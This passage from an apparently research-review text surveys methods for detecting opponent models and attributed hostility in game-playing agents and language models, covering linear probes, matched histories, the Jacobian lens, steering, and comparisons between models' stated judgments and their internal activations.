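The game in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen, 2019) comes closer to attributed hostility. An officer watches a disguised traveller who is equally likely to be an ally or an enemy. The officer gains 10 points for stopping an enemy, loses 20 for stopping an ally, and loses 0.2 for each attempt. If the officer is close enough to succeed, stopping the traveller gains points on average when the probability that the traveller is an enemy is above about 0.67. The officer can also spend points on a check that identifies the traveller correctly 80 per cent of the time. One check that indicates an enemy raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8.

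The officer also updates its belief from the traveller's movements, using a model of how each type tends to move. An enemy may walk towards the allies' base first and turn for its own base only when it is out of the officer's reach. If the model assumed that enemies always head straight home, this detour would lower the officer's suspicion while the enemy was still within reach. Shen therefore trained several enemy strategies against the officer and used their average behaviour in the update.

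The officer with an explicit belief averaged −14.4 points in evaluation. An officer controlled by a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step but has no separate belief, averaged −17.7. When both trained against only one opponent strategy, they averaged −16.5 and −16.8, so the explicit belief made little difference. The recorded probability concerns the opponent's type. In this game it comes close to attributed hostility because the rules let an enemy succeed only at the officer's expense, not because the officer infers a motive.

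### Networks that learn an opponent model

Designers often don't know enough to list the types in advance. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had a network learn its own description of the opponent. One part of their system processes the state of the game, and another converts statistics about the opponent's play, such as how often it has approached the agent or retreated towards its own goal, into a short list of numbers. In one version, the system joins this list to its description of the game and estimates the value of each move. In the other, several "expert" networks each estimate the values, and the list determines each expert's weight.

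They tested both versions in a simple soccer game against an opponent that was randomly assigned to play offensively or defensively in each game. The table gives average rewards.

| Agent | Against the offensive opponent | Against the defensive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against that opponent | 0.897 | 0.504 |
| No separate opponent network | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| Opponent numbers joined to the game state | 0.875 | 0.493 |
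| Weighted experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

The opponent network recovered most of what the ordinary agent lost against the offensive opponent and did almost as well as that agent against the defensive one. Its training did not require its internal state to correspond to "offensive" or "defensive". When He and colleagues added an output trained to identify the opponent's mode, the average reward rose from 0.660 to 0.669 in the joined version and fell from 0.675 to 0.672 in the version with experts. They suggest that the experts may have grouped opponents differently from the researchers' two labels. A network trained to distinguish opponents by what beats them may not learn to separate greedy opponents from frightened ones if the same reply works against both.

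Later systems learned summaries of many different agents. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) describes the network proposed in *Machine theory of mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) as learning an embedding of each opponent, which is a list of numbers that represents it. Papoudakis and Albrecht used an encoder-decoder. The encoder compresses the record of a game into an embedding, and the decoder tries to predict the opponent's actions from that embedding and the opponent's observations. If the predictions are good, the embedding must contain something about how the opponent behaves. One version needs the opponent's observations and actions during play. The other uses only the agent's own observations, actions and rewards, which is more realistic when a rival hides its information. As a demonstration, they trained this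 second version on 25-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that played either always-defect or tit-for-tat.

In larger games with five training opponents, Papoudakis and Albrecht measured how much the embeddings revealed about which opponent the agent was facing. Full identification would score 1.61. In a chase game, the version with access to the opponent's information scored 0.85 at the end of play and the version without it scored 1.39, yet the version with access earned more reward against those opponents. The two versions used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, but Papoudakis and Albrecht likewise conclude that the amount of information embeddings carry about the opponent's identity does not directly track reward.

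### When an opponent model helps

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, examined directly whether agents use models of their opponents. Two players collect food on a small grid, and each can see only nearby squares. A network takes the opponent's visible movements as input and produces a heatmap of the probability that the opponent is heading for each square. After each game, the program creates the network's training labels by looking up where the opponent next collected food and marking that square as its earlier destination. The agent receives the heatmap as an extra input.

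They compared this agent with an otherwise similar one that had no heatmap, then set the heatmap to zero during play to see whether the agent relied on it. The table gives the difference in food collected per game, averaged over three training runs. It covers a map with seven widely spaced pieces of food and the settings in which both agents trained reliably.

| Opponent | Visibility | Advantage with the heatmap | Advantage with the heatmap set to zero |
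|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the nearest food | Poor | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Goes for the nearest food | Better | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Picks food at random | Poor | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Picks food at random | Better | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Blocks the agent's food | Poor | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Blocks the agent's food | Better | +0.02 | −0.10 |

In five of the six cases the whole advantage disappeared without the heatmap, so these agents were using it. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that part of the drop may come from giving the agents an input unlike anything in training. In settings where the ordinary agent trained badly, much of the advantage usually survived. The module had mainly made learning more stable in those settings, so a higher score would have been poor evidence that the agent used its opponent model during play.

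The heatmap helped least against the opponent that raced to the food nearest the agent and waited there to deny it. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this opponent's target is the agent itself, whose location the agent already knows. This opponent looked the most hostile of any in the experiment, since it gave up about 2.2 pieces of its own food to take roughly one from the agent. If a model of such an opponent adds little to the reward, training may do little to produce one. The heatmap also records only a destination, so an opponent that wants the food and one that wants to keep the agent from having it produce the same heatmap when they head for the same square.

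### How to train a linear probe

Most trained agents have no heatmap or labelled belief output, so researchers train a linear probe to recover the information from their ordinary activations.

The researcher first freezes the agent, so that the measurement cannot change how it plays, and chooses which layers to record. It helps to probe several, because a layer near the input may contain little more than a copy of the game record, and a layer near the output may mostly reflect the agent's next move. In a language model, the researcher also has to choose a position in the text. The last word of the game record is a sensible choice because the model has not yet started to reason, so the probe cannot pick up its written conclusions.

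The frozen agent then plays many games, and the computer saves the activations **h** at each decision together with a label, such as 1 if the opponent is an aggressor and 0 if it is not. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

Training adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant, usually with the logarithmic loss described earlier. The decoder uses only a weighted sum because a large network trained on the same activations might compute the opponent's type from a copy of the moves stored in them. Its success would then reveal more about the decoder than about the agent.

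The researcher must test the probe on games left out of its training data, which means keeping all rounds of a game on the same side of the split. If individual rounds are assigned at random instead, the probe could score well by identifying which game a round came from. In a thirty-round game with an 80/20 split, the training data would include about 23 other rounds from the same game as each test round, all with the same opponent and much the same history.

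A probe's score also needs to be compared with the scores of a linear probe trained on the agent's raw inputs and the best available predictor with access to the whole visible history. Apart from any random numbers it uses, an agent computes its activations only from its inputs, so they cannot contain more information about the opponent than the visible history does. If the probe on the activations outperforms the one on the raw inputs, the network has put the information into a more accessible form. If the strong predictor outperforms the probe on the activations, the agent has lost or never extracted some of the available information. A probe on an untrained copy of the network is a further check, because random layers also pass along some of their input.

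### A probe for an opponent's cards

For example, Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to play two-player Indian rummy, without training it to guess the opponent's hand. In this game, each player tries to arrange thirteen cards into valid runs and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the unknown top card of the deck or the visible top card of the discard pile, then discards one. Taking a card from the discard pile gives the opponent a clue to what the player is collecting.

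Mohan then ran 6,000 games, 2,000 against each of three programmed opponents. At every decision he recorded the opponent's actual hand and the 256 activations of the last layer shared by the network's outputs. He split the data by whole games and used 80 per cent of them to train a single linear layer to predict, from the activations, which of the 52 cards the opponent held. He compared its predictions with those of a card-counting method that gave equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere.

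| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

AUC is the probability that a card the opponent holds scores higher than a card it does not hold, counting ties as half. Top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's hand found among the thirteen highest-scoring cards. The probe improved AUC by 3.4 percentage points and recall by 9.9 points. The gain in recall is an increase from about 4.8 to 6.1 of the opponent's thirteen cards.

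Mohan concludes that the activations reveal more about the opponent's cards than public information alone can, but the card-counting comparison is too weak to support this. As he describes it, card counting ignores which cards the opponent has visibly picked up. If the opponent takes the seven of hearts from the pile and keeps it, every observer knows where it is, but card counting treats it like any other missing card. The agent's input includes a record of those pick-ups and of the opponent's discards, so some or all of the probe's advantage could come from information already in the input. Comparing the probe with a linear probe on the agent's 527 input numbers would show how much the network adds.

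The experiment shows that the agent's last shared layer retains usable information about the opponent, although training rewarded only good play. But the experiment concerns hidden cards, so, like the poker study by Ilanyan and Jain, it does not show whether an agent would represent an opponent's aims.

### What a hostility probe would need

The training labels determine what a probe measures. A probe trained on the opponent's next move predicts that move, while one trained on aggressor and security-seeker labels predicts the opponent's type. To measure motive, the researcher needs opponents with known motives, such as the greedy and frightened best-response programs described earlier, and games that provide enough evidence to tell those motives apart.

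Training a probe on true labels can hide an agent's bias. Suppose an agent over-attributes hostility, so that one attack puts it into an internal state that corresponds to a belief of 0.85 that its opponent is an aggressor. In the training games, 63 per cent of the opponents that produce this state are aggressors, so the probe learns to output 0.63 for it, which is the Bayesian benchmark. Because the probe has learned to correct for the agent's excess suspicion, its output does not show that bias.

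A researcher can avoid this by training the probe on cases where there is little doubt about what the agent believes. These could be prompts that state the opponent's type outright, for a language model, or long games in which the opponent's behaviour has made its type clear, for a reinforcement-learning agent. The researcher then applies the probe, without further training, to histories containing a single ambiguous attack. The output places the agent's state on a scale between two known beliefs, though it is not an exact probability. If one attack moves the reading almost all the way to the hostile end, the agent has probably over-attributed hostility. This method works only if the agent represents uncertain and settled beliefs in similar ways, which the researcher can test by checking that readings rise and fall with the strength of the evidence.

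The probe must also predict the labels better than simpler quantities do. Aggressors attack more often than security-seekers, so a probe that only counted attacks would appear to detect hostility in most games. The probe might also be tracking the agent's own low score or its intention to attack next. If any of these quantities predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the probe has not been shown to measure anything more than that quantity.

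### Testing with matched histories

One way to rule out attack-counting is to choose games in which the number of attacks doesn't reveal the opponent's type. For example, an aggressor might attack with probability 0.3 in every round, whatever the agent does, while a retaliating security-seeker attacks with probability 0.9 if the agent attacked in the previous round and 0.1 otherwise. The researcher collects many games from both and keeps a set in which every game has the same number of attacks and half the opponents are of each type.

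| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provoked game: agent | – | A | – | – | A | A | – | – | – | – |
| Provoked game: opponent | – | – | A | – | – | A | A | – | – | – |
| Unprovoked game: agent | – | – | – | A | – | – | A | A | – | – |
| Unprovoked game: opponent | – | – | A | – | – | A | A | – | – | – |

The opponent's moves are identical in the two games. In both, the agent attacks three times, the two sides attack in the same round once, and the last two rounds are peaceful, so the agent finishes with the same score. Only the timing of the agent's attacks differs. In the provoked game, each of the opponent's attacks follows one by the agent, and in the unprovoked game none does. If the two types of opponent were equally likely at the start, the correct probability that the opponent is an aggressor is below 0.01 after the provoked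 game and above 0.99 after the unprovoked one. A predictor that only counted attacks would give the same probability after both games.

If a probe separates aggressors from security-seekers in ordinary games but gives the same reading for both halves of the matched set, it is responding to the number of attacks or to something that rises with it. The researcher can then train a new probe on matched games alone. If the new probe also fails, the agent may not have kept track of who provoked whom, or may have stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The number of games matters more than the number of rounds. With 200 test games, a probe that guessed at random would often score between 43 and 57 per cent, so 56 per cent accuracy would be little evidence that a probe works.

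A probe that passes can distinguish attacking first from hitting back, but this is still a difference of type, not motive. A frightened opponent may strike first because it expects to be attacked, and a greedy one may wait for a provocation as an excuse. To test for motive, the researcher could include rounds in which both players know that the opponent is safe from attack. An attack in such a round points to greed, for the same reason as in the conditional question from the first section. The matched set would then keep the number and order of attacks the same and vary only whether the opponent was safe when it attacked. A hostility probe should give a higher reading for attacks made when the opponent was safe.

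### The Jacobian lens

Every probe depends on the labels the researcher chose. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no hostility labels because it describes a language model's activations in terms of the model's own vocabulary.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. For a language model, it can record how much a small increase in each activation at a middle layer would raise or lower the score of each word the model might produce. These rates vary between texts, but averaging them over many texts gives a single table for each layer. Multiplying a new set of activations by this table gives a score for every word, and the highest-scoring words indicate what the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later.

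In a layer with only two activations, an increase of 1 in the first might raise the score of "exploit" by 0.5 and that of "share" by 0.1. An increase of 1 in the second might lower the score of "exploit" by 0.2 and raise that of "share" by 0.3. If the activations are 2 and 1, "exploit" scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and "share" scores 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. The arithmetic is the same in a real model, which has thousands of activations and a vocabulary of many thousands of words.

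A tool that turns activations into words can reveal a suspicion that the researcher did not think to label. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used one to detect terms for exploitation that were missing from a model's written reasoning. But a high score for "exploit" could mean that the model attributes exploitation to its opponent, that it is considering exploiting the opponent itself, or that the prompt has just mentioned the idea. The researcher can leave less room for interpretation by listing the words for greed, fear, punishment and accident before looking at any output, and by comparing their scores across matched histories. If "exploit" scores equally high in the provoked and unprovoked games, its score is a poor measure of attributed hostility.

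The rates of change are also only an approximation, since a network's response to a change in its activations need not be proportional to the size of the change. The method suits agents that produce words. The rummy agent's outputs are 55 possible moves and an estimate of its prospects, so a similar table could show which discards its activations make more likely, but could not describe in words what the agent has inferred about its opponent.

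### Information that the agent may not use

The main objection to probes is that an agent can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior. Suppose a network receives the full record of a game and has learned to defect in every round. Its early layers may preserve most of the record, so a probe could identify the opponent's type from them with high accuracy, even though the agent defects against every type.

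This can happen even in a layer that controls the agent's moves. Suppose the next layer responds only to one weighted sum of the activations, **u** · **h**, while the probe reads another, **w** · **h**. If the two sets of weights are at right angles, a change in the activations can raise the probe's reading from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing **u** · **h**. The measured suspicion would rise sharply with no effect on the agent's choice.

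When Petran and Edelkamp trained the heatmap network and the agent together from the start, the early heatmaps were close to noise and the agent learned to ignore them. It rarely began to use them again, even though the heatmap network kept learning. They had to train that network in advance so that it was useful from the agent's first game. Setting the heatmap to zero showed whether an agent used it, which a probe on the heatmap could not have shown.

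Researchers can test whether an agent uses a hidden representation by steering it, which means altering the activations along the direction that the probe found, and observing whether the agent's moves change. This is the closest equivalent to switching off a separate input, which a hidden representation does not have. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an unchanged move would not show that the agent lacked the belief, because defection is the best response to any belief. In the stag hunt, however, an agent that used its opponent model should switch from cooperating to defecting somewhere near the two-thirds threshold.

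## Whether stated judgments match internal readings

A model's stated judgments of its opponents' hostility and the readings decoded from its activations can agree in three ways. They agree in ranking if both rank the opponents in the same order, from least to most hostile. They agree in level if both rate each opponent as equally hostile. They agree in their response to evidence if a new attack changes both by the same amount.

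The table uses invented figures for the first section's example, in which an attack is four times as likely from an aggressor as from a security-seeker. The internal reading follows Bayes' rule, while the stated probability starts lower and changes less.

| What the model has observed | Internal reading | Stated probability of an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| One peaceful round | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.10 |
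| One attack | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Two attacks | 0.87 | 0.20 |

The stated and internal columns have a correlation of 0.99 but agree only in how they rank the rows. After two attacks they differ by 0.67, enough to reverse the best response in the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each attack multiplies the internal odds of an aggressor by 4 but the stated odds by only 1.5. If the stated odds were instead a tenth of the internal odds in every row, an attack would multiply both by the same factor and only their levels would differ. A model that answered 0.48 every time would match the average internal reading, but its answers would not rank the rows at all.

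A rating from 1 to 6 and a probe's weighted sum of activations are in different units, so researchers can compare how the two rank cases but need a common unit to compare their levels.

### A model that always gives the same answer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "yes" every time, so it was right in exactly 50 per cent of cases. Its answers were useless, although its output probabilities ranked the cases well.

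Just before answering, the model scores "yes" and "no" separately. For a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the margin between the two scores was larger for the valid one 89 per cent of the time. But the margins lay about 4.6 standard deviations on the "yes" side of the point where the answer switches. When the researchers moved that point, using other logical structures to decide how far, accuracy rose to 81 per cent. A linear probe on the model's activations reached 90 per cent, so this change closed about three-quarters of the gap between the answers and the probe.

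A model that labels every opponent friendly may likewise represent some as friendlier than others. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for an uninformative answer. If the margin ranks the cases well, the threshold is in the wrong place. If only a probe ranks them well, the model holds information that does not reach the answer. If neither does, the model may not hold the information at all. They saw this last pattern when the model had to track an ant's position over a long series of moves on a grid. The margin picked the correct position in 54 per cent of pairs and the probe in 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

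### Is the malice missing or withheld?

Their experiments concerned logic and positions, but a model that seldom attributes malice raises the same problem. One example is the doctor story that Wu and Shi used, in which Dr Bauer discovers that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer fraudulently. Depending on the version, Bauer tells nobody, the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents then rate how far Bauer was motivated by duty, concern for others, self-interest and the wish to harm.

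Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had already given this story to five models. Across the four versions, the models' average ratings of duty correlated with those of human respondents at 0.84 to 0.97, though each correlation is based on only four averages. But when Bauer reported the fraud, all five models rated his wish to harm lower than people did, by 0.69 to 2.35 points on the six-point scale.

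A model might give low ratings because it does not represent any malice in Bauer. Or it might represent the malice but not report it, perhaps because it was trained not to say such things about people who report fraud. Wu and Shi tried to separate these explanations in Gemma 4 12B, whose activations they could read. Its ratings of the wish to harm were 0.47 to 0.97 points below the human ones, depending on the version. When Bauer stayed silent, the model also rated his duty and his concern for others lower than people did, so its ratings were not more favorable across the board.

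### One scale for probes and ratings

To train their probes, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday stories in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why someone acted. In one story, Tom tells the landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog. Depending on the version, he does this because the lease forbids pets, because he worries about the dog, because he hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. Three volunteers sorted the texts by motive, and 98 per cent of their judgments matched the intended label. Wu and Shi also wrote versions that denied the wish to harm, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting hostile words alone.

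The model then read the doctor story and one statement to rate. At the point where it was about to produce a digit, the researchers recorded both its activations and the probability of each digit from 1 to 6. They put the probe's reading and the average rating on a common scale with the formula

(value − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive).

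The averages come from the everyday stories, so a value of 1 means as much of the motive as in stories that state it, and 0 means as much as in stories that state its opposite. Wu and Shi treated duty as the opposite of the wish to harm, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. If ratings of a wish to harm average 3.6 for stories that state it and 1.2 for stories about duty, a rating of 1.8 becomes (1.8 − 1.2)/(3.6 − 1.2) = 0.25.

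Wu and Shi preregistered the work, filing their hypotheses and decision rules before the final run. The first registration covered only the wish to harm, and they departed from it in several ways, including how they built the scale. The second followed a pilot and covered all four motives. Under its rule, they would conclude that ratings differed from internal readings only if the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero both when Bauer went to the compliance department and when he went to the authorities. The final run used 200 new simulated respondents per version and matched the pilot to within 0.02. This match offers limited reassurance, because changing the personas hardly affects Gemma's ratings. The registration kept them from changing the analysis later, but the final run did not test the finding on new material.

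| Motive | Bauer told | Internal reading | Rating | Rating minus internal reading (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Compliance | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Duty | Authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 (0.40 to 0.84) |
| Concern for others | Compliance | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Concern for others | Authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 (0.49 to 0.87) |
| Self-interest | Compliance | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
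| Self-interest | Authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) |
| Wish to harm | Compliance | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Wish to harm | Authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 (−0.15 to 0.06) |

(Rounding explains why some differences are 0.01 off.)

The internal readings and the ratings of the wish to harm were both low. They rose to 0.53 and 0.46 respectively when Bauer went to the newspaper. Wu and Shi conclude that the model reports about as little malice as it represents. They also conclude that it reports more virtue than it represents, because the ratings for duty and concern were well above the internal readings.

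### How firm the result on malice is

A low internal reading is informative only if the probe can detect malice in this story, so Wu and Shi added a sentence stating that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt. The internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, and the rating to between 0.52 and 1.02. Giving Bauer a reason to resent Schmitt, without stating his motive, raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The probe for self-interest did worse on a similar test. When a sentence made the two doctors rivals for a position, the rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The match between the two measures of self-interest is therefore weaker evidence than the match for the wish to harm.

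In both registered versions, the malice rating was below the internal reading, as it would be if the model did not report all the malice it attributed. This finding has its own statistical weakness, because the estimated gap lies at the very edge of its interval. Wu and Shi obtained the intervals by repeatedly drawing 70 stories at random from their set, with repeats allowed, and retraining the probe each time. Nearly all of these draws gave a less negative difference than the full set, so the procedure seems to have shifted the result towards zero. Another standard method corrects for such a shift by mirroring the interval around the estimate. It would give −0.30 to −0.12 for the compliance version and −0.36 to −0.15 for the authorities version, and both intervals exclude zero.

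A gap of 0.12 to 0.15 on the common scale corresponds to roughly 0.3 to 0.4 rating points. On average, Gemma rated the wish to harm 0.70 points lower than humans did, so if the gap is real, withholding could explain about half of that difference. The study detected no suppression, but it does not rule out some.

The excess of reported virtue is much larger, and it persisted when Wu and Shi chose different zero points for the scale, but exaggeration may not explain all of it. Gemma rated Bauer's duty higher than the duty of people in stories that named duty as the motive. One of the statements it rated was that Bauer "wanted to do the right thing", and reporting insurance fraud is a clearer case of doing right than reporting a neighbour's dog. The ratings may reflect how good the act was, while the probe measures something resembling a stated reason.

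### Malice in the model's own words

The story about Stephan, the insurance employee, tests whether the model mentions malice unprompted. In the original study, 201 people explained in their own words why he had acted as he did, and 23 of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues (8.5 to 16.3 per cent, depending on the version). One of Gemma's 400 completions mentioned such a wish (at most 1 per cent in any version).

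When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, the share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. The model therefore does attribute malice to someone who reports wrongdoing, at least when the story supplies a reason. This fits the conclusion that it seldom represents malice otherwise. It would also fit a model that had learned to avoid making accusations without evidence, since the grudge provides some. Nobody showed people the version with the grudge, so it is unclear whether the model then attributed more malice than people would.

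Bauer and Stephan are fictional, and the stories don't give their motives, so neither the ratings nor the explanations can show whether people or the model judged them correctly. If people are too ready to see malice, the model's lower ratings could be better.

### Moving the ratings by steering

Wu and Shi also steered the model to test whether changing its activations would bring its ratings to the human level. For each motive, they took the average activations for stories with that motive and subtracted the average for stories with the opposite motive. For the wish to harm and self-interest, they added a multiple of this difference at one layer as the model was about to answer. The average rating reached the human level at 0.88 of the difference for the wish to harm and 0.92 for self-interest. For the two benevolent motives, they subtracted a multiple of the difference instead. The rating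 of concern for others reached the human level at 0.27, while the rating of duty hardly moved until 0.8 and then dropped steeply, matching the human level at 0.90.

Steering towards the wish to harm also raised ratings of self-interest almost to the human level, and it raised ratings of concern for others, which were already too high. The direction therefore evidently represents more than malice. Random changes of the same size usually left the model unable to answer with a digit, so not just any disturbance would produce the orderly shifts seen along the chosen directions.

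In their first study, Wu and Shi also tried steering with the probe's own weights. Small shifts barely changed the ratings, and large ones made the answers unusable. The averages that moved the ratings and the weights that decoded the motive are therefore different directions in the same activations. The steering results show that the ratings respond to information related to motive, but not that the model computes them from the quantity the probe decodes.

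### When the question changes the reading

The internal readings come from one open model, capture only what a weighted sum can recover, and were taken after the model had read the statement it had to rate. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found that this timing can matter a great deal. They gave eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, 100 conversations of ten turns each. After each turn, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. They also trained probes for these four states and read them before and after the question.

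Ratings were only weakly related to probe readings taken before the question. A rise of one standard deviation in these readings went with a rise of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for readings taken after the question. The question shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their level at the same point in a reply to the user's ordinary next message. A neutral question about the length of the last response shifted them just as far. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe readings taken before the question fell.

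Martorell and Bianchi studied what models report about themselves, and judgments of someone else's motive may behave differently. But a similar effect could make Wu and Shi's two measures agree with each other more closely than the rating agrees with what the model represented before it saw the statement. For a game, the researcher can take one internal reading at the end of the record of play, before asking about the opponent, and another just before the model answers. If the first is low and the second high, the question may have prompted the suspicion.

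### Comparing both measures with a known fact

In a game with programmed opponents or hidden cards, researchers can check both the internal reading and the stated judgment against the truth. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu did this with three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in three kinds of game.

In each round of the repeated games, a model chose between two actions against an opponent that played each with a fixed probability. In the poker game, three players each held one card from a deck of twenty. In The Chameleon, players who know a secret word take turns giving one-word clues, while one player, the chameleon, does not know the word and tries to blend in.

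The researchers trained linear probes on activations recorded just before the model chose its action. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the same game record and asked it for the hidden fact. A question about beliefs could not have influenced the internal reading, because that reading came from a prompt that asked only for an action. The drawback is that the two measures come from different prompts, whereas Wu and Shi took both from the same one.

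| Game | Hidden fact | More accurate measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game | Opponent's probability of each action | Internal reading |
| Repeated game, before the first round | Equilibrium strategies of both players | Internal reading |
| Poker | Opponent's card | Internal reading |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Internal reading |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Stated answer |

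(At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.)

Sobotka and colleagues attribute the exception to their method. They had no suitable probe for the secret word, so they measured how closely the model's activations resembled its own representation of each candidate word. This was the only internal reading that did worse than the stated answer, and also the only one they had not trained on correct answers.

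Internal readings were more accurate than the models' stated answers, and this advantage mostly remained when the researchers reworded the repeated game as a business decision between two chief executives, so it did not depend on the games' abstract wording. It also mostly remained in versions of Qwen3 without instruction training, so training a model to be helpful and agreeable is unlikely to be the main reason its answers are less accurate.

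### Harder inferences about the opponent's type

Both measures became less accurate when identifying the opponent took more steps. In the easiest case, the prompt described two possible types, for example one that plays action A with probability 0.28 and one that plays it with probability 0.63. The model had to estimate how often the opponent had played A and match that frequency to a type. For the larger models, accuracy was above 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

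In a harder version, each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, so the model had to keep two counts, and accuracy fell below 65 per cent. In the last version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would behave and compare this with the record. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

This last version comes closest to a judgment of motive, because the types differ in what they gain from each outcome. It still doesn't test attributed hostility, because in Sobotka and colleagues' example the two players' payoffs always sum to zero, so both types gain only when the model loses. They also acknowledge that the versions differ in more than the number of steps. A more flexible probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline, so the weighted sum was not the only reason for it.

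Writing out their reasoning before answering can help models identify types. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did this, were more accurate in the red-and-blue version than in the easiest one. Nobody outside the companies that made these models can read their activations, so their internal readings are unknown.

### What the probe learns from the experimenter

The comparison between the two measures is not quite fair, because the probes for the repeated games were trained on about 2,600 games labeled with the correct answers, while the models answered without any such training. A probe's success might therefore reflect what it learned from those labels.

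Sobotka and colleagues therefore made the comparison with raw inputs recommended in the previous section, testing Llama in the repeated games. Their linear predictor received every past action and payoff, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the descriptions of the two types.

The raw-record predictor estimated the opponent's probability of each action almost as well as the probe did. That probability is close to a simple count of past actions, so the probe's success there is little evidence that the model inferred anything. The raw-record predictor did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did clearly better. A weighted sum of the raw record cannot compare a frequency with two candidate strategies, so Llama must have done some of that comparison before the probe read its activations.

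They also measured how much a probe could shorten a coded list of the opponents' types by using the activations, when it could learn only from the part of the list already sent. A probe that needs many labelled games to become accurate shortens the list little. Llama's activations still cut the list to about 54 per cent of its original length at the best layer, and Qwen's to 55 per cent, but gpt-oss's cut it only to 83 per cent.

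These checks answer the objection that the probe computes the judgment itself instead of reading it from the model, but the probe still has the advantage of being trained on correct answers. Such training can teach it to correct the model's bias (see the previous section). The probe will then look more accurate than the model's answer, even if that answer faithfully expresses the model's suspicion.

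For a fairer comparison, the researcher could use the same labelled games to learn a simple correction to the model's stated answers, such as the shifted threshold that Villuri and colleagues fitted, and apply it in new games. If the corrected answers were as accurate as the probe, the original gap would have come from a consistent error in reporting. If the probe still did better, the activations would contain information about the opponent that the answers lacked.

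Sobotka and colleagues also found that a probe on the model's activations at the moment of action could predict its later stated belief more accurately than it could predict the truth. The stated answers therefore had some connection to the model's state during play, even when they were wrong.

### Responding to each new move

A model can identify its opponent correctly and still respond badly to new evidence. Sobotka and colleagues measured this with the log-odds test described earlier. For two possible types, *z* and *z*′, the observed change in round *t* is

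Δₜ = ln[*b*ₜ(*z*) / *b*ₜ(*z*′)] − ln[*b*ₜ₋₁(*z*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*′)],

where *b*ₜ(*z*) is the probability given to type *z* after round *t*. The correct change depends on how likely each type was to play the opponent's latest action, *a*ₜ:

Λₜ = ln[*P*(*a*ₜ | *z*) / *P*(*a*ₜ | *z*′)].

The Bayesian coherence coefficient for round *t* is the correlation between Δₜ and Λₜ across many games.

For the types that play A with probabilities 0.63 and 0.28, the log-odds of the first type should rise by ln(0.63/0.28) = 0.81 if the opponent plays A and fall by 0.67 if it plays B. A model that starts at 0.50 should therefore move to 0.69 after seeing A. If it moves only to 0.60, it has made half the correct change in log-odds. A model that always makes half the correct change still has a coefficient of 1, because the coefficient measures whether observed and correct changes rise and fall together, regardless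 of their overall size. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed changes to correct ones, which is 0.5 in this example. Neither figure depends on the starting belief, so a model that begins a game far too suspicious can score perfectly on both.

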